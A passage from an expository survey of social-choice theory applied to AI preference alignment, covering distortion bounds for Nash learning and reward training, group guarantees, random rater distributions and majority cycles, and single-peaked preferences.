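Nash learning has a lower worst-case figure, but it can still do worse than Borda on a particular population. In the first set of utilities, Nash learning picks A once $\eta$ exceeds about 39, while Borda still picks B, whose average utility is 1.86 times as high. The bound also comes from a contrived example, with a passionate minority, a nearly indifferent majority and many otherwise identical responses.

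The ratio also depends on where zero is set. In the example with the special response, adding 0.5 to every utility would leave every comparison unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.3 to 1.18. Max-min training had a similar problem with its choice of zero.

The assumption that all raters share one $\eta$ may matter more in practice. It treats error rates as a measure of how much people care, so a rater who answers carelessly looks the same as one who has little at stake. If one group of raters is more hurried than another, the pairwise shares will understate the hurried group's interests, even with unlimited data.

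### When training has to stay near the starting policy

Developers normally limit how far training can move the policy from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues model this as a hard limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. Nash learning still guarantees a distortion of at most about $\eta/2$, while the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially in $\eta$.

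A version of their example has $\eta=10$ and three responses, X, Y and Z. Of every 1,000 raters, 999 value Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. The other rater values Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. The starting policy almost never produces Z, and the limit keeps Z rare, so the choice is effectively between X, with an average utility of 0.1, and Y, with 0.001.

But nearly all the training comparisons involve Z. X and Y both lose to it almost every time, but Y wins slightly more often (0.10% against 0.06%) because one rater strongly favors it. Standard training therefore scores Y above X and moves the policy to a response worth a hundredth as much. If raters compared X with Y directly, X would win 73% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to affect the fit. At this $\eta$, Nash learning is guaranteed to lose at most a factor of 5 in welfare.

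The example requires Z to appear in the data about 1,100 times as often as X or Y, yet almost never in the policy's own output. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting policy itself, which is closer to common practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which Haghtalab also co-wrote, studies this case for standard training with one change, reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before policy training. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) report in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that, with clipping, distortion grows at most in proportion to $\eta$ if both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the starting policy. That is the same rate as Nash learning, up to a constant.

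The distortion of standard training can be unbounded at any fixed $\eta$ if developers do not draw the two responses in each pair independently. Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, does not draw them independently.

The guarantee for Nash learning also holds when developers use a penalty instead of a hard limit, but it is less informative because it compares the trained policy only with policies that are no further from the starting policy than it is. With a very heavy penalty, the policy hardly moves, so the guarantee can hold even when training has achieved almost nothing.

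### Guarantees for groups

An average over everyone can hide a group that does badly. Brodkey and colleagues require the same guarantee within every group on a list fixed in advance, such as users over 50 or users with children. Their policy can give people different mixes of responses depending on their groups. They compare each group's result with the best single mix for that group, so unlike max-min training, their method doesn't require deciding which group is worse off.

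If the groups did not overlap, developers could run Nash learning separately on each. But a user who belongs to several groups can receive only one mix, and treating every combination of memberships as its own group would turn ten groups into as many as 1,024.

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, GLHF, instead keeps one mix and one weight for each group:

1. When a rater arrives, it forms a weighted average of the mixes for the rater's groups.
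2. It asks the rater for one comparison. In the main version, one response comes from that average and the other is a random choice from the rest.
3. It updates the mixes of all the rater's groups in favour of the winner, and gives more weight to groups whose mixes did better than the average.
4. After the last rater, it averages the policies from all the rounds.

With enough data, each group's distortion is at most the formula given earlier. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. No algorithm can guarantee lower distortion if group membership is unrelated to preferences. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the running example, a policy that could recognise the two groups would give A to one and B to the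 other. Every rater would then get a utility of 1 under either set of utilities, more than any single response achieves.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured welfare on the ratings of people left out of training. They also ran a synthetic study in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. These are the average distortions for the worst-off group when comparisons always follow the ratings:

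| Method | Coffee | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The formula gives no guarantee here because error-free raters correspond to an infinite $\eta$, yet the losses are modest. Brodkey and colleagues also simulated noisy coffee comparisons with $\eta=4$, where the guarantee for each group is 2.07, and GLHF's worst group had a distortion of 1.09. Both results suggest that ordinary populations are far from the worst case, although the evidence is limited to four coffees and six answers to one question.

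Nash learning did worse for the worst-off coffee group than serving all four coffees equally often. It raised average welfare over the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The size of this gap depends partly on the choice of groups, which Brodkey and colleagues made by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data, deliberately including some groups with unusual tastes. They did not test standard reward training, so the experiments do not show whether its worse theoretical bounds matter in practice.

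### What a second comparison reveals

All these results concern average utility, but many people would also want to avoid responses that please some raters at the expense of others. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to every rater and another worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. One comparison per rater is not enough information to make that choice, because an indifferent population and a polarised one can produce the same data.

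Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out exactly what is missing. They use the earlier linear model, in which each rater has a vector of feature weights $\theta$. They assume that every rater's vector has length 1, that raters answer without error, and that developers can find a pair of responses whose features differ in any chosen direction $q$.

One comparison per rater is then enough to maximise average utility. A rater's answer to a question with random direction $q$ is the sign of $\theta\cdot q$. Multiplying $q$ by that sign and averaging over many directions cancels the parts at right angles to $\theta$ and leaves a fixed multiple of $\theta$. Using a new rater for each question gives the same multiple of the average $\theta$, from which developers can calculate any response's average utility.

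This is compatible with the limit proved by Gölz and colleagues because the assumptions differ. Here every $\theta$ has the same length, so nobody cares more than anybody else overall, which rules out a passionate minority facing an indifferent majority. The free choice of questions also matters. Ge and colleagues note that with a fixed list of responses, even complete rankings cannot guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best.

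Single comparisons don't show how widely raters' opinions of a response are spread. Suppose responses differ only in detail and warmth. In one population, half the raters want more detail, half want less, and nobody cares about warmth. In another, raters are split the same way over warmth, and nobody cares about detail. Every comparison splits both populations evenly. A very detailed response of neutral warmth would divide the first population and leave the second indifferent, but a developer can't tell from single comparisons which population they have.

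Asking each rater two questions can distinguish the two populations. The first question compares a detailed, warm response with a brief, cool one, and the second compares a detailed, cool response with a brief, warm one. Each rater in the first population picks the detailed response both times or neither time, while each rater in the second picks it exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of $\theta$. One comparison is enough if raters also report whether their preference is strong, as they did for HelpSteer3, provided that "strong" means the same gap in utility to everyone.

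Knowing the distribution allows developers to pursue several other goals:

- **Risk-adjusted welfare** is average utility minus a multiple of its standard deviation across raters, which counts against divisive responses.
- **Nash welfare** is the average logarithm of utility, which gives more weight to gains for people who have little. It requires all utilities to be positive.
- **Top-choice welfare** applies to a set of responses and counts each rater's favourite within it. In the running example, offering both A and B gives everyone a utility of 1.

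Collecting a second comparison from each rater does not help if the rule ignores who gave it. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still holds for Borda and maximal lotteries however many comparisons each rater gives, because both rules use only the pairwise shares. A rule that kept each rater's answers together could find the special response in the earlier example. If raters' errors are independent, that response wins both of its comparisons with two other responses 31% of the time, compared with 25% for any other response. Developers would have to keep rater identifiers, which Ge and colleagues say preference datasets typically lack. Having only one comparison per rater also limits tests of simulated raters, because it does not show how one rater's answers are related.

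Asking raters to pick the best of three responses instead of two may also help. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and others that, under suitable conditions, these answers identify nearly everything about the population. For example, they would distinguish the population split evenly between two opposite rankings from the one split evenly among all six, because only in the second does anyone rank B first.

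Developers could also record how long raters take to answer. Federico Echenique, Alireza Fallah and Michael Jordan have studied response times as a sign of preference strength, on the idea that people decide faster when they care more about the difference. This requires no extra effort from raters, but developers would have to separate reading time from deciding time, since longer responses take longer to read regardless of how strong the preference is.

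## Random rater populations and the frequency of majority cycles

How much the choice of rule matters depends partly on how often raters' rankings produce a majority cycle. To estimate this frequency, theorists usually assume a rater distribution, the probability distribution from which raters' rankings are drawn, and work out which profiles it tends to produce. The frequency varies greatly with the distribution, and also with the number of raters and responses.

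### Five ways to draw a profile

Impartial culture gives each of the $n!$ rankings of $n$ responses probability $1/n!$, so we can sample a rater by shuffling the responses. The raters share no opinion, so every pair of responses splits 50–50 in the population. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, surveyed 130 papers with experiments on rankings. They call impartial culture highly unrealistic, yet 54.6% of the papers used it and 16.2% used nothing else.

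The Luce model gives each response $i$ a positive weight $w_i$. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second from those that remain, and so on:

$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_{i+1}+\dots+w_n}$$

Another way to sample a ranking is to draw a waiting time for each response $i$ from an exponential distribution with rate $w_i$ and rank the responses from shortest time to longest. The chance of ranking $i$ above $j$ is then $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores $\log w_i$. Luce raters therefore share one scale of quality and differ only by chance. When all the weights are equal, the model reduces to impartial culture.

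The Mallows model starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they reverse. If a ranking reverses $d$ pairs, its probability is

$$\frac{\phi^{d}}{Z},\qquad Z=(1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)\cdots(1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{n-1})$$

The Mallows model gives every rater the central ranking at $\phi=0$ and reduces to impartial culture at $\phi=1$. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, build each rater's list by going down the central ranking and inserting the $i$-th response at position $j$ with probability proportional to $\phi^{i-j}$. With $\phi=0.5$ and central ranking ABC, a rater starts with A, puts B below it with probability 2/3, and then puts C last, in the middle or first with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. About 38% of raters end up with ABC and 5% with CBA. Researchers often treat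 the central ranking as a hidden truth and $\phi$ as a measure of how unreliable the raters are.

A mixture of Mallows models has several groups, each with its own central ranking. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the population, a ranking has probability

$$\sum_g p_g\,\frac{\phi_g^{\,d_g}}{Z_g}$$

where $d_g$ counts the pairs it reverses from that group's central ranking. To sample a rater, pick a group at random, then draw from its Mallows model. This is the natural choice for raters who want different things. The running example is a mixture with $\phi=0$, central rankings ABC and BCA, and shares of 0.51 and 0.49. As Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022) point out in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, a great deal depends on the central rankings: two that differ in one pair give highly correlated preferences, while two opposite ones do not. With enough groups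 a mixture can describe any distribution accurately, according to Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*. That flexibility also means that calling a population "a mixture" says little until someone specifies the groups.

In the urn model, earlier raters influence later ones. The urn starts with one copy of each of the $n!$ possible rankings. Each rater draws a ranking at random, records it, and returns it with $\alpha\, n!$ extra copies before the next rater draws. A simulation doesn't need to store the urn, because after $t$ raters the next one copies a randomly chosen earlier rater with probability $t\alpha/(1+t\alpha)$ and otherwise picks a ranking uniformly at random. Larger values of $\alpha$ produce larger blocs of raters with identical rankings, as might happen if many raters had read the same article. At $\alpha=0$ there is no copying, and the model again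 reduces to impartial culture.

### Three raters and three responses

Three raters and three responses are the smallest case in which a cycle can occur. Each rater has one of six rankings, so there are $6^3=216$ profiles, all equally likely under impartial culture. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A only when one rater has the ranking ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. These rankings can be assigned to the three raters in six ways. The reverse cycle requires ACB, CBA and BAC, which gives another six profiles. So 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, contain a cycle.

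More raters make cycles somewhat more common. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, gives the limiting chance of a Condorcet winner as 0.9123 and credits Guilbaud, who found it in 1952. We can check this. Score a rater +1 for preferring A to B and −1 otherwise, and do the same for A against C. The two scores agree when A is first or last, which happens two thirds of the time, so their correlation is $\tfrac23-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$. With many raters the two margins follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation, and both are positive with probability $\tfrac14+\arcsin(\tfrac13)/2\pi$. Any of the three responses could be the winner, so

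$$P(\text{Condorcet winner})=3\left(\frac14+\frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\right)\approx 0.9123$$

The remaining 8.8% are cycles. If the three majorities were independent coin tosses, the figure would be 25%. It is lower because each rater's own ranking is consistent.

The same calculation for the other distributions gives very different results:

| Rater distribution | Chance of a cycle with 3 raters | With a very large number of raters |
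|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Luce, weights 4, 2 and 1 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Mallows, $\phi=0.5$ | 3.1% | 0% |
| Equal mixture of three Mallows groups with central rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, $\phi=0.5$ | 5.9% | 100% |
| Urn, $\alpha=1/6$ | 3.6% | about 6% |

(The last figure comes from Liu, Long and colleagues' *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. At $\alpha=1/6$ and with many raters, the shares of the six rankings are equally likely to take any combination of values, and a simulation found cycles in about 6% of combinations.)

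With three raters, impartial culture (5.6%) and a population split into three groups whose preferences form a cycle (5.9%) are almost impossible to distinguish by their cycle rates. With many raters, the rates are very different. Under the Luce and Mallows models, cycles arise by chance in small panels and disappear as the panel grows. In the three-group mixture, the population's majority preferences are themselves cyclic, so a larger panel is more likely to show the cycle.

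In a small panel, the size of the majorities doesn't help to distinguish accidental cycles from real ones. Any cycle among three raters has three majorities of 2 to 1, which look decisive even when they arise by chance. In the mixture, each majority in the population is only 52.4%. Dong and colleagues give a cycle less weight when its closest pair is near 50–50, which seems sensible for population shares. But applied to the raw votes of three raters, this rule would give accidental and real cycles the same weight.

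### What happens as responses multiply

A language model can produce far more than three responses. Liu and colleagues start from the condition given in the first section, that some set of scores can reproduce every majority preference exactly when there is no cycle. They then prove that under impartial culture, with $n$ responses and any fixed number of raters from three upwards,

$$P(\text{cycle})\ \ge\ 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

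for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The same holds for the Luce model if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, though the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

We can see why by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. Under impartial culture, a rater's ordering of one group is independent of their ordering of another, so with three raters each group independently has a 1/18 chance of containing a cycle. The chance that no group contains one is $(17/18)^{n/3}$, which is below 5% once there are 159 responses. This calculation ignores the other triples, so the true chance of a cycle is higher. For Luce raters the chance per group is no longer 1/18, but the limits on the weights keep it above a fixed positive number, so the same argument works.

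The second main result concerns the Condorcet winner. With $m$ raters, its probability shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half of $m$, rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three raters and −2/3 for five. Having eight times as many responses therefore divides the chance of a winner by about 2.8 with three raters and by 4 with five. For an even number of raters the exponent is −1, because a tied comparison doesn't count as a win.

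This rate was already known under impartial culture for odd numbers of raters. May settled the case of three raters in 1971, and Sauermann (2022) settled the rest in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*. With three raters and $n$ responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches $2.78/\sqrt n$, which with a small correction gives about 26% for 100 responses and 9% for 1,000. Liu and colleagues extend the rate to populations in which some responses are better than others.

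For the numbers of responses that people actually compare, winners are much more common. These are exact or numerical values collected by Harrison-Trainor for impartial culture:

| Raters | 3 responses | 5 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 84% | 73% |
| 5 | 93% | 80% | 67% |
| Very many | 91% | 75% | 58% |

Sauermann proves that a Condorcet winner is least likely to exist when the responses are arranged in a circle and each rater ranks them in order around it from a random starting point, not under impartial culture, as some theorists had thought. For three responses, this distribution is the population of three equal groups from the first section. With three raters and 100 responses, it produces a Condorcet winner only 3% of the time.

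### Cycles that affect the winner and cycles that don't

A majority cycle may involve only responses that nobody would choose. Suppose three raters all rank response A first and order 159 others at random. The chance of a cycle among the others is at least 95%, so scores almost certainly cannot reproduce every majority preference. But every rater prefers A to all the others, so any sensible rule picks it.

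Liu and colleagues give a closer case with four responses. A beats B with 51%, B beats C with 51%, and C beats A with 54%, while D beats A, B and C with 53%, 52% and 51%. D is the Condorcet winner despite the cycle among the other three. It also comes first under Borda, where its pairwise shares sum to 1.56, against 1.52 for C. No set of scores can match all six majorities, but this matters little if the trained policy only ever produces D. It could matter if a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the policy then continues to produce the other responses too.

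Only a cycle among the top responses affects the winner. Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, the responses divide in exactly one way into ordered sets, each a single response or a cycle, where every member of a higher set beats every member of a lower one. If the top set is a single response, that response is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise, a maximal lottery gives all its probability to responses in the top cycle, though some of them may get none if the cycle has more than three members.

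So the exponential result is of little use in deciding which response a policy should give. The result about the vanishing Condorcet winner does bear on the choice of rule, but the winner becomes rare only with many more responses. At $n=159$, where the cycle has at least a 95% chance of occurring, three raters under impartial culture still have a Condorcet winner about 21% of the time.

### How far the theorems reach

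Both theorems hold the number of raters fixed while the number of responses grows. Elections usually have many voters and few candidates, and the result depends heavily on which limit is taken first. In a Luce population, the share preferring $i$ to $j$ is $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$, and these shares never form a cycle. Scores of $\log w_i$ reproduce all of them, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner. A reward model can therefore fit the population's preferences perfectly, while a panel of three drawn from that population will almost certainly show a cycle if it ranks enough responses. The theorem describes how misleading a small panel can be, but it doesn't show that a reward model can't represent the population's preferences.

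Adding raters fixes this in principle, but it takes many raters if the responses are close in quality. When one response has 1.1 times the weight of another, the panel needs about 1,200 raters for its majority to favour the better one 95% of the time. With thousands of responses whose weights all lie between two fixed limits, many pairs will be closer in weight than that.

The theorem also depends heavily on its limits on the weights. Liu and colleagues call it surprising that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely even if one response has a large advantage, but how soon that happens depends on the size of the advantage. If one response has weight 100 and every other response has weight 1, 99% of raters prefer the favourite to any given alternative. With three raters, the favourite is the Condorcet winner about 97% of the time against 100 alternatives and about 29% of the time against 10,000.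 The number of alternatives has to reach roughly the square of the advantage before a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely.

The simulations in the paper don't test this range. They used three to six raters, 100 to 400 responses and a million runs per setting, and gave one response a weight between 1 and 1.65 times that of the rest. At a weight of 1.65, 62% of raters prefer that response to any given alternative. The results closely matched the predicted rate, which confirms the mathematics for mild advantages.

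The third assumption is that raters draw their rankings independently. This can be relaxed a little, since Liu and colleagues prove that the winner still vanishes if a minority of raters, such as one in five, have arbitrary rankings. The urn model departs further from independence because each rater may copy any earlier one. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) describe a partial workaround in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*. If the order of the raters doesn't matter, we can treat them as independent for each fixed value of some hidden common influence, then average over its possible values.

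### When raters largely agree

The Mallows model gives a quite different picture. The chance that a rater puts the central favourite first is

$$\frac{1}{1+\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^{n-1}}>1-\phi$$

and this holds for any number of responses. At $\phi=0.5$, each of three raters puts the favourite first more than half the time, so at least two of them do so more than half the time. A Condorcet winner then exists with a probability above 50% even among a million responses. At $\phi=0.2$ the figure is about 90%. And with many raters, as Caizergues and colleagues note, the favourite wins with a probability that tends to 1 for any $\phi$ below 1.

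This is consistent with the Luce theorem. Luce weights of 1, $\phi$, $\phi^2$ and so on give exactly the same chance of a first place, and the same 50% guarantee at $\phi=0.5$. But those weights shrink towards zero as we add responses, while the theorem requires them to stay between fixed limits. The results differ because they make different assumptions about whether the extra responses are mostly about as good as the best one or mostly much worse. For samples from a single language model, either seems possible, and it probably varies with the prompt.

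Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy warn that simulations that fix $\phi$ and vary the number of responses make raters look far more united on longer lists, only because the lists are longer. With $\phi=0.5$ and three responses, a rater reverses 0.9 pairs on average, or 60% of what random shuffling would produce. With 100 responses, a rater reverses about 97 of the 4,950 pairs, which is 4% of the random figure. They propose fixing this percentage instead and calculating the $\phi$ that produces it. As responses are added, $\phi$ then rises towards 1, the favourite's chance of being ranked first falls towards zero, and the guarantee above no longer holds. The real rankings they examined behaved more like this version.

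Distributions in between produce intermediate results. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations with 15 voters whose preferences depend on distance in a space of political positions. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with 50. Under impartial culture, a very large electorate has a Condorcet winner only 51% of the time with ten alternatives. The next section shows that cycles can disappear if raters differ along only one dimension.

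### Which rules these assumptions favour

Liu and colleagues argue that the shortage of Condorcet winners favours Nash learning, because without a Condorcet winner it mixes several responses and so preserves minority views, while fully optimised reward training settles on one. Halpern and colleagues make a similar argument for lotteries in general, saying that when majorities form a cycle, the mix reflects the unresolved disagreement. This is convincing for the mixture of three groups, where each group has a different favourite and a maximal lottery gives each response a third of the probability.

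It is much less convincing for the distributions in the theorems. Raters in a Luce population differ only in their random choices about the same scale, so there are no minority views to preserve. A lottery based on three raters' votes would mostly reflect sampling error. Nash learning based on the population's true shares would pick the single best response, as would standard reward training. Under impartial culture, all shares are 50%, so the population doesn't prefer any response to another.

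None of the three single-group distributions can produce a real conflict between rules. With enough raters, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries all choose the highest-weighted response in a Luce population and the central favourite in a Mallows one. The rules can differ on small panels, but only as estimates of the right answer, and the candidate for best estimator depends on the model. Under the Mallows model, the probability of a profile is proportional to $\phi$ raised to the total number of reversed pairs, so the most likely central ranking is the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest reversals. If Luce raters each give one comparison and every pair is compared equally often, the most likely scores are the Bradley–Terry fit, which ranks responses in the same order as Borda.

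Rules conflict in large populations only when there are distinct groups, and even then a few ranking errors can remove the conflict. In the running example, suppose both groups follow a Mallows model with the same small $\phi$. A's supporters rank B right behind A, so one swap of neighbouring responses puts B ahead. The other group ranks B first and A last, so putting A ahead of B takes two swaps. Once $\phi$ exceeds about 0.02, which corresponds to swapping two neighbouring responses 2% of the time, a majority prefers B to A, and all four rules choose B. With a 60–40 split, A remains the Condorcet winner and B the Borda winner until $\phi$ reaches about 0.38.

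## Single-peaked preferences: when raters differ along one dimension

The distributions in the previous section place few limits on the rankings a rater may hold. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles disappear under a stricter assumption. Every rater must place the responses in the same order along a line, and must like a response less the further it lies to either side of their favourite.

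### A shared axis

Suppose responses A, B and C answer a question equally well in 100, 300 and 600 words. A rater whose ideal is 100 words ranks them A, B, C. A rater whose ideal is 400 words ranks them B, C, A, because 300 is closer to 400 than 600 is. These are the two rankings in the running example. Raters who care only about length could also rank them B, A, C or C, B, A, but it wouldn't make sense for them to choose A, C, B or C, A, B, which put the medium-length response below both a shorter and a longer one.

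A profile is single-peaked if the responses can be ordered along an axis so that no rater ranks a response below both a response to its left and a response to its right. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, show that this is equivalent to requiring each rater's top two, top three and so on to form an unbroken stretch of the axis. All raters must share the axis, but it only has to order the responses, not measure the distances between them. Preferences also don't have to be symmetric around the peak. If the axis is length, for example, a rater may mind 100 extra words more than 100 missing ones.

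Preferences over three responses are single-peaked exactly when there is at least one response that no rater ranks last, because the middle response on the axis can never come last. In the running example, raters rank only A or C last, so B belongs in the middle. In the cycle of three equal groups, each group ranks a different response last, so no axis works.

### Why the median rater's favourite wins

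When the number of raters, $n$, is odd, we can order them from left to right by the position of their favourite response on the axis. Let M be the median rater's favourite, and let X be any response to the right of M. For the median rater and everyone to their left, M is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and X, so they prefer M to X. These $(n+1)/2$ raters form a majority. The same argument in reverse covers any response to the left of M, so M is the Condorcet winner.

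Majorities cannot cycle among the other responses either. If they did, some three responses would form a cycle. Call the one that lies between the other two on the axis $b$. One of the others, $x$, beats $b$, and the third, $y$, beats $x$. Any two majorities share at least one rater, so some rater prefers $y$ to $x$ and $x$ to $b$. That rater ranks $b$ below a response on each side of it, which single-peakedness rules out.

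An even number of raters can produce ties. If two raters rank B, A, C and two rank C, B, A, then A ties with C and C ties with B, although all four prefer B to A. In the running example, the 50th and 51st raters in line both favour A, so A still wins outright.

Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out pairwise majority when preferences are single-peaked. With an odd number of raters, pairwise majority always returns a ranking on these profiles and meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement to handle every possible profile. Some set of scores also orders every pair of alternatives as the majority does.

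### Median rules and misreporting

Black's result also helps when raters answer strategically. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule accepts every combination of rankings and can elect any of three or more candidates, it is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median rater's favorite avoids both.

Suppose three raters want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words, and the developer asks each for their ideal length. The average is 300 words and the median is 200. As with the scores out of 10 in the first section, the third rater can raise the average by exaggerating, but not the median. Claiming to want fewer than 200 words would lower the median, moving it further from 600.

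Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that there are many such rules. If the axis is fixed in advance, every rule that treats raters equally, respects unanimous preferences and gives nobody a reason to lie takes the median of the $n$ reported favourites and $n-1$ fixed values. Elkind and colleagues describe the fixed values as the votes of "phantom voters". Putting all the phantoms at the short end selects the shortest length that any rater wants, while spacing them evenly approximates the average. With even spacing on a scale from 0 to 1,000 words, the phantoms for the three raters would be at 333 and 667. The median of the five values is then 333, and the third rater cannot raise it even by claiming to want 1,000.

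These rules need only each rater's favourite length, but standard training data contain choices between whatever responses the model happened to produce.

### Borda can still choose a different response

An aggregation rule can miss the Condorcet winner even when one exists. In the running example, the median favourite is A, but Borda picks B, and therefore so does standard reward training on pooled labels. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives a similar case with five raters, in which training misses the Condorcet winner even though there is no cycle. To get A, developers would need a method that follows majorities, such as training on majority labels or using a maximal lottery.

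The Borda result, unlike the median of the raters' favourites, depends on where the sampled responses lie on the axis. Suppose the model also produces a 50-word answer. The 51 raters who want 100 words rank it second, and the other 49 rank it last. A's pairwise shares now sum to 2.02 and B's to 1.98, so A becomes the Borda winner.

Whether A should win depends on how a rater's dissatisfaction grows with distance from their ideal length. If it grows in proportion to the distance, A is slightly better on average, with a total distance of 14,700 words against 15,100 for B. If it grows with the square of the distance, B is much better, because A leaves 49 raters 300 words from their ideal.

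A reward model must also be able to represent a peak. A linear reward whose only feature is length can only favour longer answers or shorter ones, whatever their current length. Adding squared length as a second feature solves this. If a rater's ideal length is $p$ and their utility for an answer of length $x$ is $-(x-p)^2$, that utility equals $2px-x^2$ plus a constant, which is linear in the two features.

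### Two ways to sample single-peaked raters

Simulations usually draw single-peaked rankings in one of two ways, often named after Toby Walsh and Vincent Conitzer. Walsh's method makes each of the $2^{m-1}$ rankings of $m$ responses that fit the axis equally likely. It tosses a coin to decide which end of the axis to rank last, removes that response, and repeats with what remains. Conitzer's method picks a favourite at random, then tosses a coin to choose between the nearest unranked responses on the left and right, until one side runs out.

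With three responses, Walsh's method gives each of the four possible rankings a 25% chance. Conitzer's gives A, B, C and C, B, A a third each, and the two rankings with B first a sixth each. The gap widens on a longer axis. Under Walsh's method, a favourite in position $i$ requires $i-1$ removals from the left and $m-i$ from the right, in any order, so its probability is

$$\binom{m-1}{i-1}\Big/2^{m-1}$$

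These are the results for 11 responses:

| | Walsh | Conitzer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters whose favourite is the middle response | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| Raters whose favourite is the left-hand end | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Raters who prefer the middle response to the left-hand end | 98.4% | 72.7% |
| Chance that the middle response is the Condorcet winner with 101 raters | 99% | 64% |

Walsh's method thus assumes a broad consensus against extremes, while Conitzer's spreads favourites evenly. Both treat the two ends alike, so in a large population the middle response wins under Borda as well as by majority. Neither method would reveal the conflict in the running example, where the majority's favourite is at one end. A simulation that compares rules should therefore also include lopsided distributions of favourites.

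### How often it happens by chance

Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, calculated how often random profiles are single-peaked on some axis. Under impartial culture, the chance is at most

$$\frac{m!}{2}\left(\frac{2^{m-1}}{m!}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose $n$ raters each rank $m$ responses independently and uniformly at random. There are $m!/2$ possible axes, counting an axis and its reverse as one, and each axis fits $2^{m-1}$ rankings. With three responses, the exact chance that some axis fits all the raters' rankings is 38% for five raters, 5% for ten and about 0.01% for 25. With five responses and ten raters, the chance is at most about one in nine million.

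Condorcet winners are far more common under impartial culture, as the previous section showed, so single-peakedness is much more than a winner requires.

Single-peaked profiles are more likely under models in which raters agree more. In the urn model with $\alpha=1$, ten raters and five responses produce a single-peaked profile at least 43% of the time, largely because many raters copy one another. Under the Mallows model with $\phi=0.05$, the chance is at least 49% for 50 raters and five responses. But Lackner and Lackner cite estimates of $\phi$ from real rankings that range from 0.7 to almost 1, and they consider the chance negligible at those values. They add that if even a small real dataset is single-peaked, this is very unlikely to be an accident.

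### Recognising an axis in data

When every rater ranks all the responses, a program can search for an axis by working inward from its ends. Any response that a rater puts last must go at an end, so no axis exists if raters put three different responses last. Otherwise, the program places the end responses and repeats the check on the rest, using only positions consistent with its earlier placements. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2020), in *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph*, report that the fastest method finds an axis, or shows that none exists, in time proportional to the number of raters multiplied by the number of responses.

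The paper's own method draws links between responses. In each rater's ranking, every response after the first must be linked to one ranked higher. The profile is single-peaked if $m-1$ links are enough and no response needs more than two. If $m-1$ links are enough but some response needs three or more, the responses form a branching tree. A Condorcet winner still exists for an odd number of raters, although majorities among the other responses may form a cycle. If the links form a circle, as they do for the three equal groups, any pattern of majorities is possible.

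Most preference datasets contain only pairwise comparisons, not full rankings. These can still rule out an axis. On the axis A, B, C, anyone who prefers A to B must have A as their favourite, and so also prefers A to C. Anyone who prefers A to C must also prefer B to C, or B would come last. The shares must therefore satisfy

$$p_{AB}\le p_{AC}\le p_{BC}$$

The running example passes the test, with shares of 0.51, 0.51 and 1.00. The three equal groups fail it on every possible axis. But raters can pass the test without sharing an axis. If all six rankings are equally common, for example, every share is 0.5, which passes.

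### Nearly single-peaked profiles

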